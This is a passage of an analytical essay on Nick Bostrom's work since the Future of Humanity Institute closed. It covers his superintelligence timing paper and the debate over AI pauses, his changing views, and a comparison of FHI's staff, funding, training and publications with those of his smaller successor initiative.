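The commenter quetzal_rainbow proposed cryonics, which means preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. If cryonics works, people who die before the launch of superintelligence can still benefit from it. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that existing methods already preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone signs up. His argument for haste therefore depends partly on how few people use cryonics, since a world that used it widely would have less reason to hurry.

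### When a pause might never end

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Work might move to less careful countries or to secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a ban, so that AI would advance explosively once the ban ended. Pausing too early could also make people less willing to pause again when it would do more good.

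A temporary pause that became permanent would be the worst outcome for existing people. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait another minute. Something similar could happen without weakness of will. If the people in charge were always healthy and middle-aged, they might always prefer to wait a few more decades, and by then similar people would have replaced them. In the model itself, the remaining delay gets shorter as people wait, because the risk falls. A commenter had mistakenly thought that it would recommend the same delay again every year.

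A critic in the LessWrong discussion replied that most of the items on the list describe failed pauses. A successful pause, the critic argued, would also cover chips and algorithms, and would last until there was broad agreement that it was safe to continue. The critic added that governments already control nuclear material without having created a totalitarian world. The reply is a good answer to the claim that enforcement must lead to tyranny, but it does little to address the worry that a pause could become permanent, because people who disagree about the risk today may never agree that it has gone.

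wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, describes a more specific way for a pause to last. The post argues that the recent speed of AI progress comes mainly from growing investment, which depends on the mood of the markets. If a pause broke that momentum, investors might not return, and AI would then advance only as fast as computer chips improved. This is possible, but it applies mainly to a long halt across the whole industry. A company that has finished building AGI and delays its release for a year has something very valuable to show its investors.

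How much weight to give the danger that a delay becomes permanent depends on the initial risk from superintelligence. In the basic model, suppose safety work cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year. If the risk starts at 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years, which raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910. That wait is worth attempting unless it brings more than a 24% chance that superintelligence never comes. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait is eight months and adds less than one year to a life expectancy of 1,120, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a permanent ban would make it a bad idea.

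Bostrom therefore still prefers the self-limiting pause he described in the cosmic host paper, in which a leading developer stops until its rivals catch up. When he wrote the new paper, it was unclear which company was ahead, and any lead was a few months long. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, the two countries could agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to check that the biggest data centres were idle.

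In the LessWrong discussion, Bostrom added that if there is a pause, it may be best as late as possible. He also said that if people could somehow become safe from both individual death and the collapse of civilisation, the person-affecting view would favour developing AI much more slowly and with much less risk.

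## How much of the old institute carries on

Since April 2024, Bostrom has kept working on several of FHI's research questions, mainly ones he himself had written about at Oxford. FHI also hired, trained and housed other researchers, and MRI has done very little of this.

### The questions he kept

Existential risk is still central to Bostrom's work, and the timing paper's conclusions depend heavily on the probability that superintelligence kills everyone. But FHI usually worried about extinction because of the size of the future it would destroy, and the timing paper leaves that future out. On its assumptions, a disaster that kills everyone is only slightly worse than one that kills 99% of people. If future generations count, extinction is enormously worse, because the 1% who survived the other disaster could rebuild.

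His work on openness in AI has also continued in a different form. At FHI he asked whether sharing research and technology makes AI safer, because more people can contribute and no one falls far behind, or more dangerous, because harmful capabilities spread. The open global investment paper partly avoids this dilemma, because outsiders who own shares gain from the technology even when the company keeps its code secret.

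The same paper takes up an older worry about races to build AI. In "Racing to the Precipice", first issued as an FHI report in 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that skimp on safety to finish first. In Sandberg's summary, competitors may favour haste over prudence when the winner takes everything. Selling shares to rivals is one way to prevent the winner from taking everything.

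Bostrom's approach to controlling superintelligence has changed more. In 2012 he, Armstrong and Sandberg studied how to confine an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. In his recent papers he asks how long people should hold back a finished system and whose norms it should respect once they release it, but he offers no new method of holding it back. In the timing paper, he models safety research as a yearly percentage reduction in risk, which others would have to achieve.

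Digital minds, meaning AIs that might be conscious or have interests of their own, were a growing subject in FHI's last years. Shulman and Bostrom wrote about "super-beneficiaries", which could get far more well-being than a human from the same resources. Robert Long led a programme on digital minds and, with Patrick Butlin and colleagues, assessed existing AI systems against the best-supported neuroscientific theories of consciousness. Bostrom has published no new paper on digital minds since FHI closed. "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society" dates from his Oxford years, and he set the subject aside in both *Deep Utopia* and the timing paper.

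He is still interested in it, though. In an interview with the London Standard, he listed four challenges that advanced AI raises: aligning it, governing it, respecting the moral status of digital minds, and making sure our superintelligence gets along with any others that exist. Al-Sibai (2025), in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, considers the last two unconventional concerns, but FHI staff had been writing about both for years. The cosmic host paper, for example, fits well with work by Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord on why humans see no aliens. They found that the estimates are so uncertain that even someone optimistic about the chances of life would find it hard to rule out an almost empty universe. That is one reason to expect most of a cosmic host to be out of reach.

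### The questions he left

MRI has not continued FHI's biosecurity work. The FHI team attended meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention, proposed a British national institute for biological security and studied how to trace an engineered pathogen to the laboratory that made it. During the pandemic, Jan Brauner and colleagues, including FHI researchers, estimated how well government measures other than drugs and vaccines worked against COVID-19. Sandberg reports that their paper became one of the ten most referenced in the history of *Science*.

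FHI's technical AI safety work has no successor there either. FHI researchers worked on learning systems that people could safely interrupt, and on ways for machines to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. Ough writes that Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, after a period at FHI, helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Every major language model now depends on it. Owain Evans and two of FHI's research scholars built a test of truthfulness that the main developers still use.

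Bostrom is an author of only a small minority of the Future of Humanity Institute's listed publications, which include work on vaccine platforms, Chinese AI policy, American public opinion and the mathematics of learning agents. Research on these subjects didn't continue at MRI because the people doing it went elsewhere and MRI didn't replace them. Former colleagues pursue parts of the institute's agenda at other organisations: Ord at Forethought in Oxford, the old governance team at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Sandberg at the Mimir Center in Stockholm.

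### Whether Bostrom has changed his mind

An agenda can also change if its author's opinions do. Bostrom told Ough in 2024 that there had been "no fundamental shift in my thinking", in response to people who took *Deep Utopia*, a hopeful book, as a sign that he had become more confident about humanity's chances. He explained that when he wrote *Superintelligence*, describing the dangers was urgent and a detailed picture of the benefits could wait. His explanation is believable, but he gave it before he published his papers on ownership and timing, so it can't show that his opinions were unchanged in those papers.

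Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) calls the timing paper "a striking evolution in his thinking" and contrasts it with the caution of *Superintelligence*. Some of his earlier remarks support this. When FHI received its largest gift in 2018, Bostrom compared humanity's technological capability to a galloping stallion and its wisdom to a foal on unsteady legs, and called the money an apple for the foal. Eight years later he wrote that, on certain assumptions, people should reach AGI as quickly as possible and then pause.

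But he had considered the benefits of speed long before *Superintelligence*. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) argued that it was crucial to give a superintelligence human-friendly motivations. He also concluded that people would probably run the least overall risk by building it as soon as possible, with great care, because it could then protect them from other dangerous technologies. The timing paper's "swift to harbor, slow to berth" is close to that view, so the paper looks more like a return to his earlier position than a new one.

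Bostrom writes on his home page that many of his papers only explore the implications of particular assumptions, and that people who have read a few of them mistake these for his overall views. This is a fair general answer to anyone who finds a contradiction between his papers, and the timing paper states its assumptions openly. But the answer also makes a claim of "no fundamental shift" very hard to test, because he can describe any surprising conclusion as an exploration.

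In 2003 Bostrom worked out what follows if every possible future person counts, and in 2026 he worked out what follows if only existing people do. His choice of assumptions now puts more emphasis on the harms of delay, though it may not reflect his overall view.

Circumstances may explain much of it. In 2014 there was no nearly finished AGI to pause, and advice to be cautious mostly meant advice to start preparing. Bostrom now says that people could have used the years since to prepare, but instead "mostly spent the time on the couch munching potato chips". Someone whose values hadn't changed might still give different advice once most of the preparation time had gone.

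Al-Sibai also thinks Bostrom has "changed his tune somewhat", but the evidence for this is weaker. In 2019 Bostrom had called AI a bigger threat to human existence than climate change. When the Standard asked whether he still believed this, he replied that civilisation might destroy itself in some other way before it got to try superintelligence. He added that completely reorganising society "could be a positive thing". He did not take back his 2019 claim in either remark, and he had been writing about the possible benefits of advanced technology since the 1990s.

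His views on who should build AI have moved further. In *Superintelligence* he wanted it to be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ideals. In his 2019 vulnerable world hypothesis, survival depended on the right kind of global coordination. FHI's governance team proposed a "windfall clause" in 2020, under which AI companies would promise to share any enormous profits with the world. By 2025 Bostrom was defending a model in which private companies build AGI, keep the profits for their shareholders, and answer mainly to one country's government.

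He holds this view loosely, and supports the arrangement only as an interim one. Someone who wants AI to benefit everyone could still think that companies with many shareholders are the best way to get there from the present situation. But in his earlier work he mostly asked what arrangements humanity would need, whereas in the 2025 paper he starts with existing companies and asks how to make them tolerable. Bostrom says that he has never been inclined to strong ideological positions and has "mellowed with age", which may be the most he concedes to his critics.

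### What FHI did for other people

An institute's functions are easier to compare than its ideas. This table sets FHI beside MRI as the public record shows it:

| | FHI | MRI |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | A director and three researchers at the start, about 40 staff before the pandemic | Bostrom and a chief of staff, perhaps with an assistant |
| Funding | Several large grants, including up to £13.3m in 2018 | $380,000 in public grants |
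| Training | Research Scholars Programme, doctoral scholarships, summer fellowships | None announced |
| Seminars | Weekly graduate seminars from 2006 to 2012, frequent research meetings later | None announced, though Bostrom discusses drafts online |
| Bostrom's co-authors | Six people from 2015 to 2023 | None |
| Peer review | Most of Bostrom's papers appeared in journals or academic books | Working papers on Bostrom's website |
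| Organisations spun out | Centre for the Governance of AI, and help in starting several others | None known |

Bostrom says FHI had about 50 people at its peak, while Sandberg says about 40. The difference may come from the interns, summer fellows and visitors who were always passing through.

The 2018 gift, from Good Ventures and the Open Philanthropy Project, was the largest in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy and about 46 times the total of MRI's known grants. The comparison overstates what FHI had to spend, because the donors committed only £6 million up front and earmarked further funds for recruiting staff, according to Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018). A hiring freeze therefore blocked much of the money, and Sandberg confirms that a large part of it remained unspent.

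Part of the gift paid for the Research Scholars Programme, which Cotton-Barratt led from 2018. FHI had found that most of its job applicants were too focused on narrow topics and too little interested in linking their research to other people's. The programme gave promising young researchers two years at the institute to learn to work more broadly and make those links. The gift also covered the full costs of up to eight graduate students. FHI's doctoral scholars came from fields outside philosophy: law, engineering, computer science, clinical medicine and zoology.

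FHI helped to start other organisations besides the Centre for the Governance of AI. While he was FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh helped to set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and became its first executive director. Sandberg and Peter Eckersley, a research associate, started the AI Objectives Institute without having planned to, while they were putting off work on a joint paper.

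MRI has something close to a second researcher in its director, Toby Newberry. In 2021 he and Ord wrote a technical report, listed in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers*, on the "parliamentary approach" to moral uncertainty, an idea Bostrom helped to develop. Someone who can't decide between moral theories imagines a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be true, and does what the delegates would agree on. Newberry can therefore probably help with the substance of Bostrom's papers as well as with administration, though he hasn't published research under MRI's name.

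### A fairer comparison

Comparing MRI with FHI at its peak exaggerates the effect of the closure. The hiring freeze and the departures that followed had already broken up much of the institute. Its seminars were tailing off by late 2022, and most of the functions in the table had shrunk or stopped by the time Oxford closed it. If FHI had stayed open at Oxford but had been unable to hire, it would have offered little more than MRI does.

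MRI is closer in size to FHI in its first years. The Oxford Martin School gave FHI £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, or a little under £190,000 a year. MRI's known grants have averaged a bit over £100,000 a year since FHI closed. Both figures leave out other income, and a pound bought much more in 2006, but the gap is far smaller than the one in the table.

With a director and three salaried researchers, FHI reported 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and chapters, and five books between November 2005 and July 2007. Sandberg admits that some of this work was on less relevant subjects and was done to satisfy funders. Even so, four people with little money produced a great deal, and they soon had research programmes of their own. A small organisation can have several researchers who publish, so MRI's concentration on one person looks like a choice, or at least not a result of its size.

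The Centre for the Governance of AI left the university in 2021 to get away from the faculty's restrictions. Independence gave it more room to hire, and it has since grown into one of the leading organisations in its field. Leaving the university therefore doesn't explain why the Initiative is small. Bostrom has used his independence to avoid running an institute.

### What Oxford cost

One of FHI's administrators invented a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. It took that many to get one small grant into FHI's account within the faculty, after both the funder and the university had approved it. At five minutes an email, that is about 26 hours of work, or more than three working days.

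The refusal of the COVID-19 grant did much more harm. FHI's forecasters were already giving several governments tailored analysis, and their site reached 10,000 users a day. The grant would have paid for worldwide forecasts, which might have warned of a second wave. Jan Kulveit, who led the project, told Ough that grants moved too slowly for the crisis, and that he began to worry the same thing would happen with other risks FHI studied. An independent nonprofit could probably have taken the money within days. MRI could also take such a grant quickly, but it has no forecasters.

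Smaller rules also took up attention. The university criticized staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. Talented staff put a lot of work into protecting the researchers from all this. One administrator had a law degree from Yale and had started as an unpaid intern doing office chores. Bostrom recalls that Tanya Singh worked 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks at a time.

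In return, FHI got the protection of Oxford's name, which helped because hardly anyone took human extinction or superintelligence seriously as academic subjects when the institute opened. In a 2018 poem, Bostrom describes FHI as a superhero whose spandex costume blends in with the scholarly gowns, and says its "unusual proclivities" are safe from ridicule there. That protection matters much less now that governments and the largest technology companies discuss the same subjects. The relationship wasn't always hostile, either. FHI's publication list includes a 2019 paper on black holes co-written by Christopher Timpson, the philosopher who had become the faculty's chair the year before.

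### Bostrom's papers, before and after

If administration was holding Bostrom back, his output might have risen once he was free of it. His CV lists nearly 240 items, but about two fifths are reprints or translations. The table below counts only the entries under his heading for journal papers, which also covers working papers. The last column includes the two newest papers from a copy of his home page kept by the Longterm Wiki.

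| | 2006–2014 | 2015–2023 | 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 26 | 5 | 3 |
| In a journal or magazine | 25 | 4 | 0 |
| With co-authors | 9 | 2 | 0 |

The count leaves out the Oxford paper on digital minds, which has not yet been published. It puts the cosmic host paper in the last column, though that paper may belong partly to FHI.

The big drop in Bostrom's output came around 2015, when FHI was becoming rich and famous, long before the freeze. Including two chapters in academic books, his total for 2015 to 2023 is seven, less than one a year. Since April 2024 he has finished two or three papers in 32 months, which is about the same rate or slightly faster. He is still producing papers, but too few to show that freedom has made him more productive.

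Bostrom was running an institute of dozens of people for much of the middle period, but administration isn't the only thing that affects these numbers. He spent several of the years before the closure writing *Deep Utopia*, which isn't in the table, and part of 2024 promoting it. Some of the 2006 papers were new versions of older work. The numbers also aren't adjusted for length, so a reply to a critic counts the same as a long working paper with a dozen tables.

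The other two rows show a clearer change. From 2015 to 2023, Bostrom co-wrote four of his seven pieces, counting the book chapters. His co-authors were Armstrong, Shulman, Sandberg, Thomas Douglas, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn. Six of the seven pieces went to journals or to Oxford University Press. Since leaving, he has written alone and published on his own website. He lists these papers as working papers and could still send them to journals, so the row on peer review may change. He seems less likely to start co-writing again while he has no research colleagues.

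### What he needed the institute for

Bostrom's defenders can point out that he had his most influential ideas before FHI existed. He alone wrote the paper defining existential risk, published in 2002, and the simulation argument and "Astronomical Waste," both published in 2003. If he mainly needs time to think, a chief of staff and a few grants may preserve most of what mattered, and a department would only take up that time again.

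He can also respond faster. "Racing to the Precipice" took three years to go from a technical report to a journal. If the timing paper took as long, the journal version would appear in 2029, when its advice might be useless. Journals are more to blame for this delay than Oxford, since FHI could release a report whenever it liked. But a university faculty judges people by their journal articles, and Bostrom no longer has to meet that standard.

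However, freedom from administration helps only the person who has it. The move to MRI will seem a small loss to someone who thinks the essential work was Bostrom's, but a large one to someone who also counts *The Precipice*, the pandemic research and the methods now used to train language models.

Sandberg thinks FHI's value came from people thinking together, and Bostrom's career offers good evidence for this. Bostrom developed *Superintelligence* within FHI's AGI study group, whose members discussed the work in progress and wrote papers of their own alongside it. He also worked with Douglas and Sandberg on the "unilateralist's curse". They showed that when any one of several well-meaning people can take a step that affects everyone, a mistaken step becomes more likely as the group grows, because only one person has to misjudge it. If each person independently has a 10% chance of wrongly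 thinking a harmful step worthwhile, the chance that someone takes it is 10% with one person and about 65% with ten.

The office encouraged this sort of work. Notes stayed on the whiteboards for days or weeks so that people could add to them. Sandberg often didn't make it to his desk in the morning because someone would stop him to explain something while he was still in his dripping raincoat.

Sandberg's historical examples, Los Alamos and the cafés of Vienna, are less convincing because people remember the groups that achieved something and forget similar ones that didn't. He doesn't claim that FHI was close to their level. He also quotes a member who thinks there is no template for replicating FHI, because its success depended on the right rare people and a particular intellectual culture. That member compares copying its structure to a cargo cult. If this is correct, MRI couldn't have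 recovered what FHI had just by hiring more people.

Carla Cremer would not want FHI brought back in the same form. She thought much of its work was poor and that it was wrong to treat each risk separately. She told Ough that Bostrom led autocratically and overrode signs that things were going wrong, much as a brain can override the body's signals of stress. She said you might want stubbornness in a philosopher, but perhaps not in the head of an institute in a deeply political setting.

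Cremer's criticism of Bostrom's leadership no longer applies, since he has hardly anyone to lead. Her criticism of the research may apply more than before, because MRI has no one on its staff who disagrees with its approach. FHI did have such people, and its publication list includes a paper by Cremer and Jess Whittlestone on early warning signs for the democratic governance of AI. Researchers can ignore a critic who works alongside them, but they are more likely to know what she thinks.

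FHI's own staff suspected that too little of its work reached people outside the institute. In 2019 they listed threats to FHI in a shared document, which stayed private, and voted on them. The suggestion that too much research ended up in private documents, where it had little wider effect, got ten votes, and no suggestion got more than 15.

Bostrom now handles criticism better in some ways. He posts drafts that are open to comment from anyone, and he replies to many of the criticisms. Readers of the timing paper corrected one of its tables, which a journal's referees might not have done, and raised the objections that most professional philosophers would have.

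But people who join a long discussion about the best date for superintelligence have mostly accepted that it is coming. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, by contrast, O'Sullivan (2025) criticises technology's "prophets" for presenting it as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risk at another institute and respects FHI's scholarship, told Ough that the paperclip maximiser belongs to an outmoded style of forecast, because AI seems to be heading towards many systems rather than a single one that takes over the world. Referees for a philosophy journal wouldn't necessarily raise such points either, since their job is to check whether the conclusions follow. To answer Cremer's complaint, Bostrom would have to seek out colleagues from political science, sociology or ecology who would question the premises before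 he starts to calculate.
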